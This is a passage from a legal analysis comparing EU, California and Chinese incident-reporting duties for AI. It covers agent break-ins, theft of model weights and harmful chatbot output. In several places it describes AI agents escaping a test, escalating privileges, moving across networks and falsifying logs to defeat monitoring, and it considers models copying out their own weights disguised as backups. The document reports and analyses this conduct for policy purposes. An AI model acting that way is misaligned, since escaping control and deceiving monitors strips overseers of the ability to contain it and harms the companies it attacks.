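Herbosch and Hannes Bastians argued in October 2026 that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite their article for the view that the Act's definition arguably does not cover the attack, which is the opposite of the article's conclusion.

The conclusion about Hugging Face is defensible on the analysis above, but it depends on at least one of two disputed readings. Either a serious cyberattack is itself a serious incident, or the theft of the credentials infringed data protection law. The attack was also a strong case for reporting because the victim had live systems, the developer had signed the Code, and the model was probably already on the market.

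The warning about the future is easier to accept, because a small change to any of those facts could remove the duty to report. If the agents had only posted messages on an abandoned website, it would be hard to identify a listed harm. If Meta had been the developer, the Code's cyberattack category would not have applied. If OpenAI had used only a research model from a new pre-training run, it could have contested whether the Act applied.

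Where the harm occurs might also matter. The definition of a serious incident does not specify a location, but Regnier's statement concerned effects on the EU's internal market, and the breach of Australia's Medicare portal may have had none. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred, where the EU was affected and how the companies have changed their safety practices since. The first question suggests that the Commission does not assume the reports it has received are complete.

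GovAI identifies similar problems and proposes extending the reporting duty to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which would remove most of these doubts.

### China's duty on the victim

China's measures apply to networks, so the arguments over testing and release do not arise. If a Chinese developer's agents escaped a test and broke into a Chinese software hosting company, the hosting company would have to report the break-in, provided its network suffered enough harm.

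On the majority reading, the company would have to report only if the damage made the incident at least relatively major, for example by causing 5 million yuan in direct economic loss. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which left customers' models and datasets untouched, would probably be a general incident, but recovery costs could raise its grade. If the company paid 40 engineers 2,000 yuan a day each for 30 days of repairs, it would spend 2.4 million yuan and have no duty to report. If it also paid outside investigators 3 million yuan, the total would be 5.4 million, and its duty to report would depend on whether the CAC treats investigators' fees as a direct loss.

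The developer has no duty to report the harm on the victim's network, but it might have to report harm on its own. According to KQED, the Hugging Face agents exploited a flaw in an internal OpenAI service that fetches software, gave themselves greater privileges and moved from machine to machine in the company's research network until they found one with internet access. If a human intruder had done that in China, the company would have regarded its network as compromised, and the measures hardly distinguish between human and machine causes. The developer and the victim can therefore both be operators of a harmed network in the same incident. The developer's loss would seldom be large enough to require a report, though, because the agents need its machines to keep running.

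The flaw itself might be reportable as a security defect under the separate network data regulations if it was serious enough to threaten the public interest. The authorities could then learn about the flaw without learning about the agent.

In July 2025, before the CAC issued the present measures, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* counted China and the EU as the only jurisdictions with incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. It may have included China because of the country's rules for generative AI services, whose reporting duty concerns unlawful content and would not normally cover a break-in by an agent.

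### Verdicts

In the table, "clear" means that the company must report the event, "no" means that it does not have to, and "arguable" means that informed lawyers could disagree. None of the events injures anyone.

| Law | Event | Verdict | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | An agent hacks another company without deceiving its developer and does less than $1 billion in damage | No | |
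| California | An agent does the same and falsifies its logs to defeat monitoring | Arguable | Cal OES guidance on "materially increased catastrophic risk", or a judgment in a case brought by the Attorney General |
| EU | An agent built on a released model copies many people's medical records | Clear | |
| EU | A signatory's released model carries out a serious cyberattack that causes none of the Act's four harms | Arguable | A Commission statement on whether the Code's breach category stands alone, or a court ruling |
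| EU | A non-signatory's released model does the same | No | |
| EU | An unreleased model causes one of the four harms | Arguable | A ruling by the Court of Justice on the exclusion for research models, or an amendment to Article 3(63) |
| China | The victim loses at least 5 million yuan or the personal information of a million people | Clear | |
| China | The victim passes 5 million yuan only by counting the cost of its investigation | Arguable | CAC guidance on direct economic loss |
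| China | The developer's agent harms only the victim's network | No | |
| China | The agent also compromises the developer's own network, below every threshold for a relatively major incident | No | |

The Commission could settle its part of the dispute most quickly. It already has at least one report from OpenAI, and naming the provision that required it would tell other developers whether an attack without a listed harm counts. Cal OES could do nearly as much by explaining which condition the Hugging Face attack did not meet, and whether the falsified logs have changed its view.

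## Theft or leak of model weights

A developer can easily keep the theft of its model's weights quiet. The only trace may be an entry in its own logs, and the model keeps serving customers as before, whereas an AI agent that breaks into another company leaves a victim who can complain. A government would still have good reason to want early warning of the theft.

### A copy that nobody can recall

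While a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can refuse a request, record a conversation or close an account. Anthropic found that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and it banned and reported the accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes this partly to Anthropic's control over the system its models run on. A developer can do none of this with a copy running on someone else's hardware. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on such a model are "effectively meaningless". He was talking about models whose developers publish the weights, but the same is true of a stolen copy. The developer cannot patch or withdraw it, and may never learn how many other copies exist.

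In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted a file-sharing link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies kept circulating, and within weeks hobbyists were running the smallest model on laptops. No known disaster followed, and the leak probably helped open research. But LLaMA was far weaker than the models of 2026, so the leak is little evidence of what would follow a theft today.

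In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model from the French developer Mistral on Hugging Face under the name "Miqu". Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older model. He did not treat it as an emergency. The leak shows that a developer's own security cannot fully protect its weights once customers also hold copies.

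How much a theft matters depends partly on the model's capability and the thief's computing power. Under Commitment 6 of the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory does not have to protect the weights of a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. This is sensible because a thief gains little from stealing a model when a better one is free. A thief also needs enough computing power to run the copy. For a very large model, that is an obstacle for an individual but not for a government or a well-funded criminal group.

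### The EU: a deadline but no listed harm

In a hypothetical theft with no other complications, an intruder exploits an unknown flaw in a developer's storage software on 3 March and copies the weights of its most capable model, which is on sale in Europe and California. The intruder takes no customer records and alters nothing. The developer's security team finds the transfer on 10 March. The theft has caused no injuries, and nobody knows who has the copy.

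If the developer has signed the Code, its initial report to the AI Office is due by 15 March, under the five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. The Code's glossary, which Zacherl reproduces, defines exfiltration as "access or transfer" of weights or associated assets from secure storage, by the model itself or by an unauthorized actor. Opening the file therefore counts as exfiltration, even if the developer cannot confirm from the logs that the intruder finished downloading it.

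Apart from the conflict with the Act's list of harms described earlier, a signatory could argue that the five-day limit does not cover an ordinary theft. The limit applies if the involvement of the signatory's model "led to" the breach, and in this example the model was only what the thief took. Read strictly, that wording would cover only cases such as a model that copies itself out or helps a thief get in. This reading is hard to reconcile with a definition that includes unauthorized actors, so a signatory would be unwise to rely on it.

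The structure of Recital 115 gives the developer a better argument. The recital deals with serious incidents in one sentence, then turns to cybersecurity, where it covers model theft and accidental leakage. This suggests that legislators saw theft mainly as something a provider must prevent, and only secondarily, if at all, as something it must report. If so, a theft without further harm would be only a near miss, and the AI Office might learn of it much later from a revised Model Report.

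A developer that has not signed the EU's Code of Practice, such as Meta, must report a theft only if it led to one of the Act's four harms. The theft itself does not cause death, injury or disrupted infrastructure. Under the European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, it does not count as serious harm to property either, because the developer still has its weights and can use them as before. The developer has lost exclusivity, which may be worth billions, but the draft's test is better suited to physical damage than to copied secrets. The Act's definition of a serious incident also requires an incident or malfunction of an AI system, and a stored file does not malfunction when someone copies it.

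The remaining harm is an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Models sometimes memorize passages of their training data, including personal details, but whether their weights therefore contain personal data is unsettled in data protection law. If they do, and the developer protected them badly, the theft may involve an infringement of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The large-scale interference with rights described in the draft guidance is also conceivable, because the training data may concern millions of people. However, a theft does not prove that security was bad. On balance, a non-signatory would probably not have to report this theft, though a careful one might do so anyway.

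Such a company would take some risk by not reporting a theft. Article 55 separately requires adequate protection against theft, and the European Commission can question companies about that duty and fine them for breaching it. The Commission also asks non-signatories to report how they intend to comply with the Act. A company that wrote there that it would report stolen weights would find it harder to argue later that it didn't have to.

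The theft would not necessarily mean that the developer had broken the security duty. Under the Code, signatories should plan for an outside attack by roughly ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. A foreign intelligence service can spend far more. The AI Office would have particular reason to want a report if a signatory met this baseline and still lost its weights.

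### California: stolen, but not yet reportable

In California, a developer doesn't have to report a theft of model weights by outsiders to Cal OES until someone is hurt as a result. SB 53's weights category requires an injury, and none of its other categories fits such a theft if it has caused no harm.

Under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, both unauthorized access to model weights and loss of developer control must result in death or bodily injury to meet the definition of a critical safety incident. Some summaries of the law are unclear about this. For example, National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes a critical safety incident as unauthorized access to weights "or a loss of developer control resulting in death or bodily injury", which could easily be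 read as applying the injury condition only to loss of control.

SB 53 also requires a large developer to explain in its published framework how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorized transfer by insiders or outsiders. A theft might expose a failure to follow that framework, but the developer has no duty to report the failure to the state.

### China: what a copy is worth

If the same theft happens to a developer in Shanghai, the reporting duty depends on the stolen data. Weights are data under the Data Security Law, which covers any record of information in electronic form. Most law firms read the rules as requiring a report within four hours only if the developer finds that the theft is at least a relatively major incident. The theft could reach that level because of what the weights are or how much they are worth.

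Authorities list important data in catalogues for particular sectors and regions, and companies must identify and declare their own. It is unclear whether any authority has told a developer that its weights belong in such a catalogue. A 2024 national standard on classifying data lists effects on the country's scientific strength as one sign that data is important. This would favor including the weights of a leading model, especially one with strong hacking skills. However, the CAC's March 2024 rules on sending data abroad let companies assume that their data is not important unless the authorities have notified them or published a notice. Those rules do not govern incident reports, but a developer would surely cite them.

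If weights are important data, their theft must be reported, though, as described earlier, it is disputed whether the leak must also pose a serious threat. Core data, a more strictly regulated class, concerns national security and the lifelines of the economy. It would probably cover weights only if the model were used for military or comparably sensitive purposes.

A theft of model weights could also be reportable if it meets the threshold of 5 million yuan in direct economic loss. Latham & Watkins describes the thresholds in the guidelines, which don't include a method for valuing a loss. Suppose the model cost 150 million yuan to train, a company would pay 30 million for a license to it, and the investigation and repairs cost 2 million. The theft would meet the threshold if the loss were valued by the training cost or the license price, but not if only the investigation and repairs counted.

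| Way of valuing the loss | Loss | Grade | Report due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation and repairs | 2 million yuan | General | No, on the majority reading |
| A reasonable license fee | 30 million yuan | Major | Yes |
| Cost of training | 150 million yuan | Particularly major | Yes |

The word "direct" supports using the lowest figure, since the developer still has a working model and can keep selling it. The cost of training looks like the wrong measure for the same reason. The license fee has some support in criminal law, because a 2020 judicial interpretation allows Chinese courts to use a reasonable license fee to value a trade secret that someone has stolen but not yet used or disclosed. The CAC might not take the same approach. A developer cannot commission a valuation within four hours, so the prudent course is to report first and correct the grade afterwards.

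Zhong Lun describes a separate duty to report suspected crimes to the police, which is more certain to apply because breaking into a company's systems to copy its trade secrets is a crime. The police could therefore know of a theft that the cyberspace authorities never hear about.

The reporting route would change in two other cases. If a state body has formally classified the weights as a state secret, which is conceivable for a model built under a defense contract, the secrecy law requires immediate remedial steps and a report through the secrecy administration. If thieves took a power company's copy of a model from a network designated as critical infrastructure, the company would have one hour to report it, while the model's developer would have four hours to report the theft of the same file.

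### Insiders, models that copy themselves, and imitators

Theft by an employee is harder to classify than theft by an outsider, because the employee may have had permission to access the weights. That permission does not extend to removing them, so the copying should still count as exfiltration under the Code and as unauthorized under SB 53. The Code's definition of insider threats covers senior managers, disgruntled staff, infiltrators and accidental leaks. In China, the cause of an incident hardly matters, so it makes no difference whether the thief was an employee.

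The size of model weights makes them harder for insiders to steal unnoticed. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which is much easier to spot leaving a network than a folder of documents. A developer that limits and monitors outgoing traffic has a fair chance of discovering the transfer and so being able to report it.

Self-exfiltration fits the Code better than any other kind of theft or leak. If a model copies its own weights to a rented server, the model's involvement has clearly led to the breach, and a signatory has five days to report it. A non-signatory can again argue that no listed harm has followed. In China, the analysis is the same as for a human thief, but the developer might not think of the incident as a crime because the police have no obvious suspect.

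The result in California could change if a model copied out its own weights. The weights and loss-of-control categories would still require an injury, but the deception category does not, and it may apply if the model disguised the transfer, for example as a routine backup. The developer would still have to find a materially increased catastrophic risk, but a copy running where nobody can switch it off would be stronger evidence of that than the Hugging Face attack was. If the model copied itself openly and left accurate logs, it would have deceived no one, and its developer would not have to report the copy unless it caused an injury. This distinction is odd, because the copy is equally beyond control in both cases. No agent is publicly known to have copied out its own weights in the 2026 break-ins.

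A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a company sends a model many questions through its public interface and trains its own model on the answers. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, have both called this "stealing", according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Models Going Rogue Fuels Debate on Cybersecurity* reports that experts disagree about how much Chinese companies such as Moonshot depend on distillation.

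None of the three laws would normally require a report of distillation. The Code's definition requires someone to have accessed or transferred the weights from storage, which distillation does not involve, and SB 53's weights category does not apply even if someone is later hurt. In China, a flood of fake accounts might slow a service down, but the operator would have to report it only if it caused a serious disruption or loss. Transformer argues that the real danger of distillation is to national security, because the capabilities end up in models whose developers have weaker safety practices and tend to publish the weights. If that is right, the reporting laws do not cover an important route by which dangerous abilities spread. Including distillation would be difficult, though, since a developer may find it hard to tell a distiller from a customer who uses the model heavily.

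### Duties outside AI law

Stolen weights may also trigger older or more general duties, most of them faster than the AI rules.

| Rule | When a theft of weights would trigger it | First deadline | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The weights contain personal data, and the theft is likely to put people's rights at risk | 72 hours after awareness | National data protection authority |
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | A covered company, such as a cloud provider, suffers a significant incident | 24 hours for an early warning | National cybersecurity authority or response team |
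| Cyber Resilience Act | Someone exploits a flaw in a product the company sells, or a severe incident affects that product's security | 24 hours for an early warning | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule of 2023 | A listed company decides that the incident is material to investors | Four business days after that decision | The public |

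Whether the GDPR applies to a theft or leak of weights depends on whether they contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a large language model does not store any. That December the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, was more cautious. It said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data from it, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. A thief with the weights can make unlimited extraction attempts, so a developer that relied on its chatbot's filters to keep personal details from coming out would lose that protection. A GDPR notification would also strengthen the argument that the developer should have reported the incident to the AI Office.

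NIS2 may be the best fit for a theft that has harmed nobody. Under an implementing regulation of October 2024, an incident at a cloud provider or certain other digital services is significant if it has caused, or could cause, the exfiltration of the company's trade secrets, which clearly include closed weights. But NIS2 has no category for AI developers, so it may not cover them all. Microsoft and Google are cloud providers, and a company that sells access to its model over the internet may be one too, since the directive counts software offered as a service as cloud computing. If the developer in the example is covered, its early warning is due on 11 March, four days before the Code's deadline. That warning goes to a cybersecurity authority, whose staff may not realize what stolen weights can be used for.

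The Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, is less suited to weight theft because it protects products rather than the company's secrets. It mostly does not cover a model that runs only on the developer's servers. In the example, the maker of the flawed storage software would have to report that somebody was exploiting its product, so ENISA might learn how the thief got in but not what was stolen.

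The SEC's rule is the only one of the four that requires public disclosure, but the company must first decide, "without unreasonable delay", whether the theft is material. A small listed developer whose whole business is one model could hardly deny that it is. Alphabet, Google's parent, has many other sources of revenue and could more plausibly argue that the theft would not matter to investors. The US Attorney General can also delay a disclosure that would endanger national security or public safety, as disclosing a weight theft might. Private companies are exempt. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reported in March that OpenAI and Anthropic both planned to go public later in the year, which would bring them under the rule.

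### Cases from 2025 and 2026

No leading developer is publicly known to have had the weights of a closed frontier model stolen or leaked in 2025 or 2026. The known cases involve other secrets or other kinds of companies.

The best documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. According to the US Department of Justice, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The files covered the hardware and software of the data centers where Google trains its models, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. A jury convicted him in January 2026. In August, the judge overturned the espionage counts for lack of evidence, left the trade secret convictions in place, and sentenced him to just under a year in prison. In an August 2025 lawsuit, xAI accused a former researcher, Xuechen Li, of taking secrets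 about its Grok models to OpenAI, and said he had admitted it in writing, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). Neither case, as reported, involved weights, but Ding copied files for almost a year, which shows how long an insider can go unnoticed.

In March 2026, a default setting in Anthropic's publishing software accidentally made nearly 3,000 internal documents public, including drafts announcing an unreleased model, The Decoder reported. Nothing suggests that the leak included the model's weights.

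The breaches at Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers, involved model weights. The company discovered on 6 October 2026 that somebody was using its internal credentials, and started telling customers the next day. At that point it had seen no sign of access to their models or datasets, according to 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*. On 24 October intruders got into its development machines through a cloud supplier. On 9 November the company said that the intruders had reached some customers' secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. It had called in the police and outside investigators, who traced the first breach to a well-known, financially motivated criminal group, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

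Accounts differ on which breach involved the weights. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026) reports that the intruders accessed "partially created" models in the first breach, while Inc. Russia, a business magazine, lists weights among the losses from the second. The intruders may not have been after the weights. 林 links the attack to "LLMjacking", in which criminals resell stolen access to other people's AI accounts.

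The three laws would probably have required little here. Fireworks mainly gives developers access to open models, so the weights were most likely customers' own adapted versions. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts a model becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, which few customers would. California's law would require a report only if someone had been injured, and there is no public sign that Fireworks has trained a frontier model. The theft of personal data did lead to notifications. Uber, one of the customers, was notifying almost 150,000 drivers that the thieves had their names, addresses and license numbers, according to Inc. Russia.

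If UNN's account is right, Fireworks told customers in its first notice that their models were safe, although somebody had already accessed some of them, and took a month to correct this. A signatory of the Code that filed its first report on 7 October would have had to send the AI Office an update by 4 November, but California would not have required one.

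## Harmful content and physical harm

Under Chinese law, a provider must report any model answer that the state forbids, even if it harms no one. EU law requires a report only if the answer leads to a listed harm, such as a death or a breach of rights. California's SB 53 exempts nearly all text and images a model generates from reporting.

### Article 14

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in effect since 15 August 2023, cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Companies that build or use such models without offering them to the public there are exempt, so they don't have to report forbidden text produced by a model still in testing.

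Under Article 14, a provider that discovers unlawful content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, and delete it. It must then correct the fault, for example by training the model further, and report to the competent authorities. If a provider finds that someone is using its service for illegal activity, it must warn the user or restrict or end service to them, keep the records, and report the activity.

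Article 4 lists most of what a service may not generate, including content that incites subversion of state power, harms the country's image, undermines national unity, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. It also prohibits "false and harmful information", a term vague enough to cover a great deal.

Article 14 sets no minimum level of seriousness and no deadline beyond "promptly". If a chatbot gave 200 million answers a day and one in 100,000 was unlawful, a provider that found them all would have 2,000 answers to report every day. Providers presumably report in batches, or report only the cases officials are likely to care about, but the article does not allow for either.

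Reporting can also be risky for the provider, because Article 9 makes it responsible for generated content as its producer. In September 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced two developers of a companion app, Alien Chat, to prison over its sexual conversations with users. A company that reports such conversations gives the authorities evidence against itself, although the leniency rules for volunteering information may reduce the penalty.

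### Harmful information on a hacked site

The 2025 incident Measures deal with harmful information separately, and their annex counts it only when someone has attacked a website or platform and altered what it shows. The incident's grade depends on how far the material spread, and meeting any one threshold for a grade is enough.

| Spread of illegal or harmful information | Particularly major | Major | Relatively major |
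|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the home page | 6 hours | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| Time on another page | 24 hours | 12 hours | 2 hours |
| Shares on social platforms | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Views or clicks | 1 million | 100,000 | 10,000 |

Cyberspace or police authorities at provincial level or above can also decide that the material spread widely enough, whatever the numbers.

Sources differ on whose sites count. AnJie Broad's *China's New Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2025) and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Releases Final Measures On Cybersecurity Incident Reporting* (2025) mention only government and major news sites. DLA Piper (2025) gives the example of an attack on a company's official website. JETRO also lists company sites and online platforms, but only larger platforms qualify for the higher grades. JETRO's list is the fullest and probably correct, so a chatbot service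 could qualify as a platform.

A chatbot's ordinary output does not meet this test, however many people see it, because nobody has tampered with the service. It would meet the test if an intruder rewrote the chatbot's hidden instructions so that it gave thousands of users a forbidden slogan. The thresholds for time on a page fit a chat service badly, but the company could count views, and at 10,000 it would have four hours to report. The test is harder to apply when a user tricks a chatbot into breaking its rules, but "tampering" seems the wrong word because the user has manipulated one conversation and left the service unchanged.

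The CAC seems to have left out ordinary output deliberately. Its draft annex, published in December 2023, four months after Article 14 took effect, already required an attack and tampering. The CAC then had nearly two years to add chatbot output before it issued the final text and did not, presumably because Article 14 already covered it.

### The TC260 guide

Unlike Article 14, a later guide from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, grades incidents. TC260 adopted it on 15 September 2025 to help providers carry out the 2023 Interim Measures, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. The guide recommends that providers prepare for incidents, monitor for them, respond, and review what happened. The recommended preparations include keyword libraries, which are mainly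 useful for catching forbidden text.

MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that the guidelines cover ten categories of incident, including content security breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks. According to LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025), the categories follow a national standard, GB/T 20986-2023.

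The CAC's reporting form for the 2025 Measures is based on the same standard but lists only nine incident types, leaving out information content. This supports the view that Chinese regulators keep separate channels for damaged networks and forbidden output, although a company could still tick "other" for a content incident.

Severity under the guide depends on the importance of the AI service and its data, the business losses and the harm to society. Incidents at Levels 1 (the most serious) to 3 call for an immediate report, and less serious ones for routine reporting. *China's New AI Safety Guide Targets Emergency Response for Generative AI* (Werner, 2024) describes harmful output that disrupts public safety as a possible Level 1 incident under an earlier draft. One of that draft's case studies concerned misleading medical information, so harmful output there covers more than political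 content.

The guide is not binding, and the legal duty to report comes from Article 14. China's national standards are either mandatory or recommended, and TC260's technical documents are neither, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The preface to TC260's draft general principles for AI applications (2026), part of the same series as the guide, describes the series as technical documents that publicize the rules and offer practical guidance. Still, a provider that ignored the guide and took a week to report a Level 2 incident would struggle to persuade an official that it had acted promptly.

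### Human-like services

Separate rules for AI services that imitate a human personality, such as companion chatbots, took effect on 15 July 2026. The CAC's draft of December 2025 focused on the user's state of mind. It required a person to take over the conversation and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact if the user spoke explicitly of suicide. It also required providers to restrict or end the service, keep records and inform the authorities if they found that a user posed a major safety risk.

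It is unclear whether the final rules kept that clause in the same form. If they did, it adds a new trigger, because Article 14 applies to unlawful content or illegal activity, and a suicidal user may have produced neither. The clause could also be read more narrowly, as aimed at users who threaten public order. Either way, Article 14 still applies to what companion chatbots write, because they are generative AI services.

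### What the Western laws reach

The EU's AI Act has no list of forbidden output for general-purpose models. Text or images matter for reporting only if they lead to a serious incident, which the Act defines to include death or serious harm to health and breaches of fundamental rights obligations.

SB 53 covers content only when a model gives expert help with a mass-casualty weapon and a catastrophe results. A frontier model that defames or deceives people, or encourages self-harm, does not cause a critical safety incident if it remains under its developer's control.

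### Banned political speech

Suppose a chatbot in China accurately describes the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989. Forty users receive the answer, and a screenshot is shared more than 1,200 times before the company notices.

Under Article 14 the company must block the answer, retrain the model and report. Here, retraining means teaching the model to withhold a true statement. Under the TC260 guide the event is an information content incident, and its level would depend mostly on how officials judge the harm to society. The 1,200 shares exceed the annex's lowest threshold, but nobody attacked the service, so the four-hour duty does not apply.

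The same answer is lawful in the EU and California, and no report is due. European law does forbid some political speech. In November 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok denied in French that the Nazis had built the gas chambers at Auschwitz for mass murder, and prosecutors in Paris investigated. An EU decision of 2008 requires member states to criminalize certain kinds of Holocaust denial. A lawyer could argue that the post infringed obligations protecting fundamental rights, but those obligations fall on states and, through national criminal law, on people. A single post would probably also be too small to count under the Commission's draft guidance, which refers to large-scale interference with rights. California would not require a report, since such speech is generally legal in the United States.

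### A chatbot and a suicide

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the chatbot discouraged him from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies that it caused the death and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

OpenAI is not publicly known to have filed an incident report with any government about the case, and none of the three regimes required one. Raine died in the United States before the EU duty began in August 2025 and before SB 53 took effect.

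If a similar death happened in France today, the EU rules would probably require a report. GPT-4o, the model Raine used, almost certainly exceeds the computing threshold above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. OpenAI has also signed the Code of Practice, which allows ten days to report a death. A company need only suspect, with reasonable likelihood, that its model contributed, and one with the full conversation in its logs would often have that suspicion.

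Deciding which deaths to report is harder. About 47,000 people a year die by suicide in the EU. If one in ten of them used a chatbot every week, 4,700 regular users would die this way each year, and in most cases the chatbot would presumably not have contributed. The provider would need to learn of the deaths and then identify the relevant conversations. It will often learn of both from a lawsuit or a news report.

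The EU duty also depends on which model the chatbot uses. In 2023 the widow of a Belgian man blamed his suicide on a chatbot in the app Chai, which ran on a version of the open model GPT-J. Training GPT-J took several hundred times less computing power than the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so Article 55 would not cover such a death even now.

Under Chinese law, the duty to report would depend on whether the chatbot's output was unlawful. Regulations on protecting minors online, in force since 2024, forbid content that lures children into self-harm or suicide. If a chatbot told a 16-year-old to go through with suicide, the provider would have to report the message even if the child was unharmed. If the chatbot wrote nothing unlawful and the child died, Article 14 would not require a report. China therefore requires providers to report near misses for one kind of harm,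 which neither the EU nor California does.

SB 53 would not require a report, because a suicide after a conversation fits none of its categories of reportable incident. Outside estimates also put GPT-4o's training compute below California's threshold for a frontier model.

California passed a separate law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which Newsom signed two weeks after SB 53. Since January 2026, operators have needed a protocol to stop their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, including by referring users at risk to crisis services. From 1 July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report must give the number of crisis referrals in the previous year and describe the operator's protocols, and it must not identify users.

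This report contains only statistics, and operators do not have to report a death. The figure will also be hard to interpret. A service that made 50,000 referrals may have more users in distress than one that made 5,000, or it may detect them better. But SB 243 has no computing threshold, so it covers small companion apps that the frontier laws miss. It covers a general assistant such as ChatGPT only if the assistant can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. People who suffer injury from a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

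### Sexual images of real people

In late December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that Grok would remove or shrink strangers' clothes in photographs if asked in a reply. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. Its definition of sexualized included people in swimwear and underwear, so not every image was unlawful. xAI, which owned X, restricted the feature in January 2026.

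There is a good case that this was a serious incident under the AI Act. Turning someone's photograph into a sexual image without consent very likely breaches data protection law, which protects a fundamental right, and the number of victims meets even the draft guidance's requirement of large-scale interference. Some victims may also have suffered serious psychological harm. xAI had signed the Code's safety and security chapter, which would have given it 15 days to report.

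xAI could have raised one substantial objection. Article 55 applies to systemic-risk models, and the program that draws the pictures may be a separate and smaller model than the one that reads the request. The answer is probably that the language model's involvement is enough, since the Code covers indirect causes, but no authority has ruled on the point.

xAI is not publicly known to have filed a serious incident report. The Commission could not yet fine anyone under the AI Act, and it acted under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It ordered X to preserve documents and opened formal proceedings on 26 January. It plainly did not need a report to learn of the images. A report could have told it which safeguard had failed and whether xAI had tested the feature before releasing it, which outsiders could not see.

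SB 53 came into force on 1 January, during the episode, but did not require a report. No one lost control of Grok, which did what its users asked, and the images caused no bodily injury of the kind the law covers. California's Attorney General opened an investigation on 14 January under other laws. US federal law does require online services that learn of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but no similar duty covers images of adults.

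A provider in China would have to report the images under both halves of Article 14, the first because of their content and the second because users had requested them. Whether the people pictured were real or had consented would make little difference, because pornography is illegal there. The 2025 Measures would not apply, because Grok's image feature had not been hacked.

### Why the lists differ

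Chinese regulators regard the spread of information as a matter of public security. In its answers about the 2025 Measures, reprinted by Huanqiu, the CAC gives preventing "adverse social impact" as a reason for prompt reports. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) describe the Communist Party's focus on "information content risks" as unwavering, even as the country's newer safety framework addresses loss of control and the abuse of open models. The consultancy Trivium China titled its note on the TC260 guide *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025), although the guide also covers cyberattacks.

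This approach is practical because a provider can find forbidden answers in its own logs, whereas it may never learn that a conversation ended in a death. It also alerts the state to some dangers before they hurt anyone.

Critics object to what the list treats as dangerous. CSET's introduction to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a translated draft of the main safety standard for these services, notes that the standard covers some cybersecurity concerns but mainly targets output the Party finds objectionable. Pornography and hate speech appear alongside criticism of the Party's monopoly on power. This mixture is a problem for safety as well as for freedom, because officials who must read reports of political jokes have less time for reports of potentially fatal medical advice. CSET's introduction to the final version (2025) also raises doubts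 about how far the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing so hard.

In the West, drafters had constitutional reasons to leave content out of reporting duties. A 2022 California law, AB 587, required social media companies to tell the Attorney General how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism and disinformation. X sued, and in September 2024 a federal appeals court held that those requirements probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A clause in SB 53 requiring developers to report offensive output would have invited the same challenge and conflicted with the advice of Newsom's working group to start with a few tightly defined harms.

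The free speech argument is much weaker for deaths than for opinions. A duty to report that a user died after a chatbot encouraged suicide concerns an event, and companies already report deaths linked to drugs and medical devices. A better explanation for California's omission of such deaths is that the Legislature reserved SB 53 for catastrophes and handled chatbots in a separate bill. That division was reasonable, but the separate bill did not require incident reports.

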